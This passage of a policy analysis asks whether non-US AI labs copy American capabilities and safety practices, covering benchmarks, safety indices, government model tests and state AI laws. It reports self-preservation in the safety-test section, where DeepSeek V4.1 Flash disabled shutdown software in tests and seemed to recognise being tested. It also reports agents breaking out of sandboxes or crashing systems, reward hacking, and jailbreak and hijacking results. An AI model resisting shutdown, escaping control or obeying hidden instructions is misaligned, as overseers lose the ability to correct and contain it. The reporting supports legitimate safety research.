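| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Best open-weight models with best of any kind, many benchmarks | 4 or 6 months on average |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models with US closed models, hacking only | 4–7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |

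Some reports give the gap in scores rather than in months, which can be misleading. In October 2026 analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence said that Chinese models trailed US ones by only 3 per cent. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, they used the LiveBench benchmark, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model 83.4. The following month, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the best US model 65, a gap of 28 per cent. New US models had come out in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that checks for made-up answers. A small gap on a test where all the leading models do well may also mean a long lag in time, because the last few points can be the hardest to gain.

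The lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a follower eight points behind is about seven months behind. If the leader gained only six points a year, the same gap would be a lag of 16 months. The lag can therefore shrink because everyone has sped up, even if the follower is still as many points behind as before.

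### Methods that started in Chinese labs

Since 2024, Chinese labs have published several methods that other developers have adopted, which is evidence that these labs do more than copy US work. Most of the methods are ways to get more out of limited computing power.

One of these concerns attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier parts of a text as it produces each new word. The model keeps a record of the text it has processed, which takes up a lot of memory when the text is long. In May 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses this record. DeepSeek reported that the record needed 93 per cent less memory than in its previous large model. Moonshot used the method in Kimi K2, as did the French company Mistral in Mistral Large 3. In 2025 DeepSeek added a form of sparse attention, in which the model uses only the earlier words that a small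 component selects as most relevant. Z.ai adopted it for GLM-5.

DeepSeek's main contribution to reinforcement learning is GRPO, the method it used to train R1. Mistral used a modified version to train Magistral, its first reasoning model. Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, have used GRPO to train their own open models.

Moonshot has worked on optimisers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of training data. For years most labs used an optimiser called AdamW. In late 2024 Keller Jordan, a researcher in the United States, published an alternative called Muon that trained small models faster. Two months later Moonshot showed how to make Muon work on much larger models, mainly by controlling the size of its adjustments, and reported that Muon needed about half as much computing power as AdamW. Moonshot then added a safeguard against sudden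 instability and used this version to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. PyTorch, the American software framework that most AI researchers use, now includes Muon, with Moonshot's change as an option.

Muon began as an American idea, and Chinese developers improved it before it came back to the United States. Most of the other methods, including GRPO, also have mixed origins. Latent attention, for example, modifies a design that Google researchers published in 2017. But US labs build on other people's published work in the same way, and this is not usually called replication.

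The adopters we can name are mostly companies and institutes that publish their models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer say much about how they train theirs. *America First* claims that US labs have made Chinese techniques central to their own models. That may be right, but outsiders can't easily check it.

### Chinese models in American products

US companies also use finished Chinese models, as Airbnb does with Qwen. In March 2026 Cursor, a US company that makes coding software, confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A Cursor employee said that about three-quarters of the computing power behind the final model had gone into Cursor's own training. Here an American company started from a Chinese company's work, the reverse of what we would expect if other countries only copied the United States.

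It's hard to say how common this is. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes Chinese open-weight models as widely adopted around the world, but urges policymakers to look closely at how people use them. Download counts can't settle this, because they include students and hobbyists who try a model once.

In February 2025 the US search company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. The retrained model kept R1's reasoning ability. A Chinese lab could similarly retrain an American model to remove behaviour the lab didn't like while keeping the model's abilities.

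### New approaches still appear in US labs first

The case for dependence is stronger for paradigms, the basic approaches that labs use to make models more capable. OpenAI showed with GPT-3 that a much larger text model could do many tasks without special training. It then released InstructGPT and, in September 2024, the first reasoning models, starting with o1. Chinese labs followed each time. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since o1, compared with six for models without this kind of reasoning, so o1 began a period of much faster progress. The jumps in hacking ability that AISI observed in April 2026 also came from US models.

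Three or four cases in six years are not many, and the first lab to release something isn't always the first to think of it. DeepSeek had GRPO before OpenAI released o1, but may have lacked the computing power to find out early how far the method could go. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, says that a shortage of computing power leaves researchers at Chinese companies less free to try new ideas. She also cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at US institutions in 2025. So some of the new approaches that count as American probably owe a lot to people who grew up and studied in China.

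China has many labs that might come up with the next advance. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading US companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones. But having more labs helps only if they try different things rather than all waiting for someone else to go first as the labs Ding described in 2023 did.

### Britain, Canada and France

Some frontier research happens outside both the United States and China. Google DeepMind belongs to a US company but has its headquarters in London. Different Epoch tables list DeepMind's Gemini models as American, as joint US and British work, or, in the entry for Gemini 3 Pro, as British. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ECI score of any model when it came out in November 2025, so Epoch's statement that every frontier model since 2023 was American depends on counting DeepMind as American.

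DeepMind has also influenced Chinese labs directly. Its 2022 Chinchilla paper found that adding training data could be as important as making a model larger. Ding and Xiao report that the race to build ever larger models, which Chinese labs had joined enthusiastically, eased off afterwards. This change of direction spread to China through a paper published by a London lab. US rules can reach DeepMind through its owner, but British law also applies to its researchers there.

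Canada has mostly contributed research that others built on. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto helped start the current wave of AI in 2012 with a neural network that recognised images far better than its rivals. In 2014 Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal introduced a form of attention for machine translation, and Google's 2017 transformer design relied on the same idea. Canadian researchers have also worked with Chinese companies. One of the 26 models in Ding and Xiao's sample was a joint project of Alibaba, the University of Waterloo and Toronto's Vector Institute.

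Mistral, in Paris, is a follower by Epoch AI's figures. Its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on the Epoch AI index, about the same as a version of Claude that Anthropic released in October 2024. R1, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, came out four months before Medium 3 and scored 139.3. Mistral has since adopted DeepSeek's attention and reinforcement learning methods. If US rules changed how models are built, the change might reach Mistral through Chinese labs, and then only if those labs had kept it.

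### How to tell copying from independent work

A lag of a few months could mean that Chinese labs are quickly copying US ones, or that both are working independently from the same published research. Both also train on much of the same data because, as Qian points out, they draw on a mostly Western internet. A long lag wouldn't show whether a lab was copying either, because a lab that invented everything itself could still trail for years if it had too few chips. Qian says DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, which could mean that its researchers are unusually efficient or that they save a lot of work by learning from others.

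A model's strengths and weaknesses are more informative. Distillation works best on subjects the prompts covered, so a model that relied on it heavily should be noticeably uneven. Kimi K3 seems to fit that description. It was excellent at front-end coding, but British and American government testers found it far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking. The Decoder suggested that distillation might be the reason. US models refuse many hacking requests, so a lab collecting their answers would presumably get fewer useful ones on that subject.

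Uneven results can have causes other than copying. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter post from August 2026, says that many AI companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on, and that US labs also struggle with uneven results. The post says the GLM-5.3 model is probably narrower than its US rivals. A lab with less money might concentrate on coding because customers pay for it, and end up with the same uneven profile without copying anyone. Tests on new problems no lab has trained for would help distinguish copying from these other causes, especially if they included both subjects where US models answer freely and subjects where they refuse.

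Evidence could also come from what happens when one route for copying closes. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware cites them as one reason the gap may widen. But the US government was also making it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, so either measure could be responsible if the gap grows. Comparing individual labs might separate the two effects, for example if a company with a secure supply of chips fell behind as soon as it lost access to Claude.

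The best test would be a capability that a US lab had developed but neither released nor explained. If Chinese labs matched it within the usual few months, copying would be unlikely unless someone had stolen the work. Dependence on US work would seem much more likely if Chinese labs consistently reached such capabilities only after the US models went on sale. Dated internal records could also show what researchers already had before a competitor's release, but labs seldom publish them.

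### How well the first premise holds up

Other countries do more than copy US techniques. This was already true of their models from 2020 to 2022, and since 2024 Chinese labs have published methods that developers in France and the United States use in their own models.

Good evidence supports a weaker claim, that Chinese labs have followed US labs on the largest changes of approach. The lag has fallen from about two years to well under one. Chinese labs have also learned from researchers in London and Montreal, but most of the work they followed on large language models was American.

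Most of what Chinese labs did in 2022 probably came from the United States. By 2026 that is doubtful for methods of training models cheaply, to which Chinese labs contribute a great deal, and there is not enough evidence to say how much of their other work is copied. A US rule that changed US labs' main approach would therefore be more likely to influence Chinese labs than one that changed the details of training, which Chinese labs increasingly work out for themselves.

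## Do followers copy safety practices as well as capabilities?

Some safety practices also make a model a better product, so competitors copy them for commercial reasons. Other practices, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, take money or time and bring in no customers. The claim that US rules can steer AI development elsewhere depends on followers copying these practices too. But US labs are most likely to drop them if no rule requires them, and followers have little commercial reason to adopt them.

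### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) improves both safety and the product. A model that has only learned to predict text may answer a question, but it may also reply with more questions or with abuse, because all of these are common on the web. To train it further, a developer asks people to compare pairs of its answers. Their choices are the training data for a second model, the reward model, which learns to give each answer a score. The scores have to fit the choices according to a simple formula:

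probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes the original model more likely to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

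Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of the method in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper showed how much the method could improve a product. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. InstructGPT also wrote less toxic text when the prompt asked it to be respectful.

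Ding found no published Chinese use of RLHF for large language models in his review of 2020 to 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in March 2023 Baidu listed RLHF among the techniques behind Ernie Bot. Zhipu, now Z.ai, did the same for ChatGLM-6B that month, and Alibaba described its own reward model in a technical report on Qwen in September. By then Meta had published a detailed account of RLHF, and Stanford researchers had found a simpler method, direct preference optimization, which learns from the same human comparisons without a separate reward model. DeepSeek used this method for its first general chatbot, described in January 2024. By that year almost every major developer was training its chatbots on human preferences in some form.

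Chinese labs began to advertise RLHF about a year after the InstructGPT paper but only four months after ChatGPT, which suggests they were responding more to a successful product than to a safety result. Some of them had probably started work before ChatGPT's release. They also later used the method for their own safety research. In October 2023 a group at Peking University published Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then raises the first score while keeping the second under a limit.

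Followers can copy RLHF without copying the values of the lab that developed it, because each developer decides which answers its raters should prefer. A Chinese developer can reward its chatbot for avoiding Tiananmen Square as easily as for refusing to explain how to make explosives. Ding thought training would never make this censorship perfect, so Chinese companies would also need to filter what their chatbots said, a burden OpenAI did not have. A US rule requiring RLHF would have been pointless, since everybody adopted it anyway, and a US rule about what to reward would not have spread to other countries with the method.

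### What Chinese developers have promised

Chinese companies have made several public promises about the costlier practices. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to define the levels of severe risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. They also promised to publish their frameworks, the documents setting out these levels and how the company would respond to them, before the next summit, in February 2025.

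In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on the safety of advanced systems. Much of this overlaps with the Seoul commitments, but the companies did not promise to stop development at a particular level of risk.

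The closest Chinese counterpart to a US lab's safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It has "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. It covers much the same risks as US labs' frameworks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems. The laboratory then tested about 20 Chinese and Western models, and its concerns and results were similar to those of Western researchers, according to the newsletter Import AI.

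So at least some Chinese researchers know the American approach well and can carry it out. But Shanghai AI Laboratory doesn't make the most widely used Chinese models, and the companies that do have been slower. Two years after Seoul, none of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published a safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). One of its reviewers dismissed the commitments that such companies had signed as "generic and used only as a reference".

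### Tests for dangerous capabilities

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025), three of the seven companies assessed (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantial tests for abilities that could help with biological or cyber terrorism. By June 2026, Meta was also reporting substantial tests, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was publishing some results. But the institute found no such tests in the reports on DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max.

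These tests take a lot of work. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists try to get its help with known weapons. Anthropic also tested versions without the usual training to avoid harm, because refusals can hide what a model can do. OpenAI compared how GPT-5.5 and experts with doctorates did on laboratory problems, and concluded that the model had reached the "High" level of biological risk but not the "Critical" one.

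Z.ai did publish one relevant result for GLM-5, a score of 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds weaknesses in real software. It presented the score as a measure of the model's ability, without discussing how attackers might use that ability. Followers have a commercial reason to copy the practice of advertising such scores, but may not use them to check a model's safety, even when they already have the results.

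The largest count of published safety tests comes from SemiAnalysis, an American research firm. It examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released from 2021 to mid-September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis found model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch. It also found that no major Chinese developer had published tests of a leading text model covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

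The figure of 3.6 per cent sounds worse than it is, partly because SemiAnalysis counted different sizes and versions of a model separately and did not apply the main model's result to the others, according to *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (عرب 48, 2026). The firm warned against using the percentages to rank companies, because they name and count their versions differently. It gave no comparable figure for US developers, who also release many minor versions. A company may also test a model without publishing the results. DeepSeek, for example, says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks internally.

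DeepSeek's claims are hard to check. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the documentation for V3.2, released in December 2025, did not mention any safety testing before release. Transformer called skipping such tests extremely irresponsible, if DeepSeek had in fact skipped them. It thought the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but was more worried about later models.

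Chinese labs' technical reports from 2026 do describe some unsafe behaviour. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, searched them for security incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The labs reported agents that used network access their test environments already allowed, and some that crashed internal systems. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, none of them reported that an agent had broken out of a properly secured environment or harmed an outside party. Such incidents may not have happened in China, or they may have gone undisclosed. A 2025 Chinese regulation requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

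The Chinese labs discussed reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, more openly than any other problem. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in a June 2026 paper that it is an inevitable result of training hard towards an imperfect goal. Reward hacking makes a coding agent less useful, so a lab has commercial reasons to study it even if it cares little about safety. That may help explain why Chinese labs publish more about it than about biological weapons.

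Other Chinese organisations do some of the testing that the companies don't publish. The SuperCLUE group released a safety benchmark in September 2023, according to *Abandoned?*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, started its own in April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the academy works with the AI Industry Alliance to get companies to take part.

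In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published an unusually critical assessment of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's public service, without funding from the company. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several of them, including a blackmail scenario. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent. Fangcun added that the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test. US researchers had already been studying resistance to shutdown, so an American style of testing did reach China in this case, though through an outside group and after the model's release.

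### Security and delayed releases

Outsiders know much less about security. The Future of Life Institute does not grade how well companies protect their models' weights, because companies rarely disclose this. Labs already want to protect their trade secrets, but a company that plans to release its weights has less reason to guard them. Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, so copying a US lab's precautions against theft would do little to keep those models from criminals.

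Publishing the weights also limits how a lab can respond to a bad test result. If Anthropic finds that a model is good at hacking, it can filter requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. An open-weight developer's main options are to hold the model back or stop publishing weights. It therefore stands to lose more from running the test, which may be one reason Chinese companies publish so few test results.

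In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, its model with exceptional hacking skills, and in June it publicly released a version with stronger safeguards. Chinese labs had not yet faced the same decision, since none had a model as good at hacking. In June Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted that China would have one by the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three possible outcomes if that happens: an ordinary open release, a gradual release that starts with ministries and trusted companies, or complete secrecy. It cites a July Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced models.

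A gradual release by a Chinese lab would look a lot like what Anthropic did. But if Chinese regulators had ordered the lab to keep a powerful hacking tool out of foreign hands, the release would not show that the lab had copied American caution. The government might have drawn its own conclusions from the American model's abilities.

### How independent reviewers grade the companies

The 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index compares nine companies on the same criteria. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing,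 gave grades from A+ to F in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades, counting an A+ as 4.3 and an F as 0.

| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | F | D- |
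| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The grades for current harms depend heavily on how the models behave in tests, including whether they refuse harmful requests and are honest. Z.ai and Alibaba got better grades in this category than Meta and xAI. But every US company did better than every Chinese one in risk assessment, which covers work such as testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders check the results. We would expect roughly this pattern if followers copy the practices that improve a product and neglect the others. The pattern doesn't fit exactly, because the grades for current harms also cover privacy, military work and past incidents.

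Nationality does not fully explain the differences between companies' scores. Mistral, a French company that signed the Seoul commitments and operates under European Union law, scored lowest, and xAI scored below two Chinese companies. Mistral and DeepSeek publish open models and trail the leaders, which may explain their scores better than nationality does.

The index measures what companies disclose as well as what they do. Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai answered the institute's survey. The public also never sees the safety assessments that Chinese developers submit to regulators. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to allow for this, but the reviewers could still only grade the evidence they had. Some criteria also reflect the institute's own views. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in 2025 against developing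 superintelligence.

Between the winter of 2025 and the summer of 2026, Z.ai's grade fell from a D to a D- and DeepSeek's from a D to an F, even though their models were getting more capable. The institute found that the US labs Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had meanwhile all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a dangerous threshold. Some now said their decision would depend on what competitors did. A follower that copied US practice in 2026 would therefore be copying a weaker promise than the one US labs had made two years earlier.

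### The US government's tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models directly, so its results depend less on what companies choose to publish. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

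Some of the tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the US models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow the attacker's instructions.

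By July 2026 the results were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on it. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than US ones. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without stating a criminal purpose, it never refused. The results suggest that Z.ai had put real effort into refusals, but they don't measure how fast Chinese safeguards are improving, because CAISI ran different tests on DeepSeek.

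Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting attacks either. The model completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable US models did so in six or seven, but they were tested without the outer safeguards that are switched on in their public versions. Kimi K3 could therefore be more useful to some criminals than a more capable US model that refuses to help them.

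The main problem with the comparison is that CAISI tested the models in different forms. In the July assessment of GLM-5.2, it used the US models through the companies' own services, including any extra programs that screen requests and answers. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, without such screening. As CAISI says, this matches how people would use the models if they hosted them themselves, but many people use Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service, where the company can add filters. The DeepSeek tests in 2025 also used downloaded models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results are therefore better evidence of what criminals can do with the weights than of how careful the companies are with their own customers.

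Researchers at the China Media Project tried a simple jailbreak on DeepSeek's own website and on Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max chatbot, and easily obtained instructions for making drugs, explosives and a biological agent, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. The same jailbreak had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, but OpenAI had since blocked it and closed the researchers' accounts after a single attempt. The test was informal, with no count of successes and failures, but it makes it less likely that the whole gap comes from CAISI's choice to download the weights rather than use DeepSeek's own service.

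CAISI also has a political role. When it published the DeepSeek results, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* replied that the agency probably had a political agenda, and that an independent index showed a steady gap, while CAISI found a growing one. That criticism was about capabilities rather than safeguards, and CAISI's praise for some of GLM-5.2's defences suggests that, on safeguards, it doesn't simply report whatever makes Chinese models look worst.

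### What happens to safeguards in copied models

A model's safeguards are partly in its weights and partly in the service around it. RLHF and similar training give the model a tendency to refuse certain requests. The company can also add filters, look for patterns of misuse and ban customers. Someone who copies the model by downloading its weights, stealing them or training another model on its answers gets none of the company's measures.

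A model's tendency to refuse comes with its weights, but people can train it out, as Perplexity did with R1's censorship, or remove it by altering the weights directly. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on misuse because it tested only what people could get from the models by prompting. People can remove refusals from American open-weight models too. A US rule that made Meta or OpenAI train better refusals into an open model would therefore protect ordinary users abroad, but it wouldn't protect anyone from people willing to remove those refusals.

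In distillation, how much caution the new model learns depends on which of the original model's answers the developer collects. If the developer asks only about mathematics and coding, the new model sees few refusals and has little chance to learn them. If the developer includes harmful requests and keeps the refusals, some of the caution should carry over. A follower can therefore copy caution fairly easily, but only if it chooses to.

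A study by CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds customised models, shows that a model trained on another model's answers can fail to pick up one of its traits. CTGT trained a model on the answers of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which refuses questions about some political subjects or gives answers favourable to the Chinese government. The new model did not always do the same. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, it said when asked that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a DeepSeek model had denied this. CTGT was mainly trying to copy financial reasoning, which may be why so little of the censorship was copied. The study doesn't show that refusals to help with weapons would disappear as well, but they would probably be just as easy to leave out. CTGT has a commercial interest in showing that customised models are safe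 to use.

### Copying or domestic reasons

Chinese labs may adopt safety measures because of pressure at home. If so, changes in US practice would affect them less. Chinese law requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, and companies that break the rules can be fined heavily or lose their licences. SemiAnalysis found that these binding rules mostly concern applications and their effects on users. They don't require developers to assess risks based on a model's capabilities.

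If domestic rules were the main influence, Chinese models would have strong safeguards on the subjects that Beijing polices and weaker ones on others. Much of the evidence fits this pattern. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic. A lab that censors mainly in the language of its home market is probably responding to its own government. The China Media Project also jailbroke DeepSeek easily with an old trick, which a company under such close regulation could presumably have blocked if regulators had cared about it as much as about politics.

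But domestic rules can't explain everything. Ding and his colleagues found that about half of roughly 20 Chinese models had a section on ethics or safety in their documentation before China had any rules specific to chatbots. Most of these sections were about bias, fairness and toxic content, concerns that Ding thought had largely come from Western organisations. The risk categories in the Shanghai framework also look more like those of US labs than those in Chinese law. The people who wrote it take part in international research on AI safety, so they may have learned from that community rather than from any one company. Some Chinese scientists had reached similar conclusions for themselves. Zhou Zhihua, who leads a prominent AI group at Nanjing University, had argued in a Chinese computing journal that researchers should not touch strong AI.

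The Chinese government is also worried about American models. The Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI could threaten China's political and ideological security, and mentioned Claude and GPT as tools that could make software weaknesses easier to find and exploit. In a speech in July, Xi Jinping had called for early warning of risks and for keeping AI under human control. If Beijing responds by requiring tests for hacking ability, Chinese labs will be doing what US labs do, but in response to American models' abilities rather than American safety rules.

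To separate copying from domestic pressure, we would need a practice that is standard in US labs, has little commercial value, and is not required by Chinese law. Published safety frameworks nearly meet these criteria. Leading US labs have had them since 2023, and anyone can easily imitate them. By June 2026, all five US companies in the AI Safety Index had published a framework and none of the three Chinese companies had, though Z.ai had promised to write one. This is the best evidence so far that costly safety practices don't spread to followers by copying alone.

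## Which US rules would change what followers copy?

American labs are more likely to keep up costly safety practices if a law requires them to. But such a law affects a foreign lab through copying only if it changes something the foreign lab copies. Some rules change the model or the research a lab publishes about it. Others change only how the company behaves, for example by making it report accidents to a state agency. We can tell them apart by asking whether a lab that copied only a US lab's papers, weights or outputs would also end up complying with the rule.

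### US rules in late 2026

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so the binding rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law (text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but puts most of the duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

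New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

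| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from January 2028 |
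| Ownership and contact details on file with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the US AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). Developers are unlikely to build a separate model for the rest of the country, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard.

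In September 2026 California also passed SB 813, which requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks. Developers don't have to use these organisations, according to the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

The main federal document, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. President Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The Accord says that turning these commitments into law may make sense "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord*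 points out that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

Federal attempts to override the state laws have so far failed or stopped short of legislation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the order and the later proposals from the White House and the Federal Trade Commission are not statutes.

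A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding new duties on audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the bill to keep stricter state laws in force. Obernolte, a Republican, has not agreed to the changes.

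The state laws might apply directly to some Chinese developers. New York's law covers models that a company deploys or operates in the state, and California's is not explicitly limited to developers based there. But California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", although it accepted that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future.

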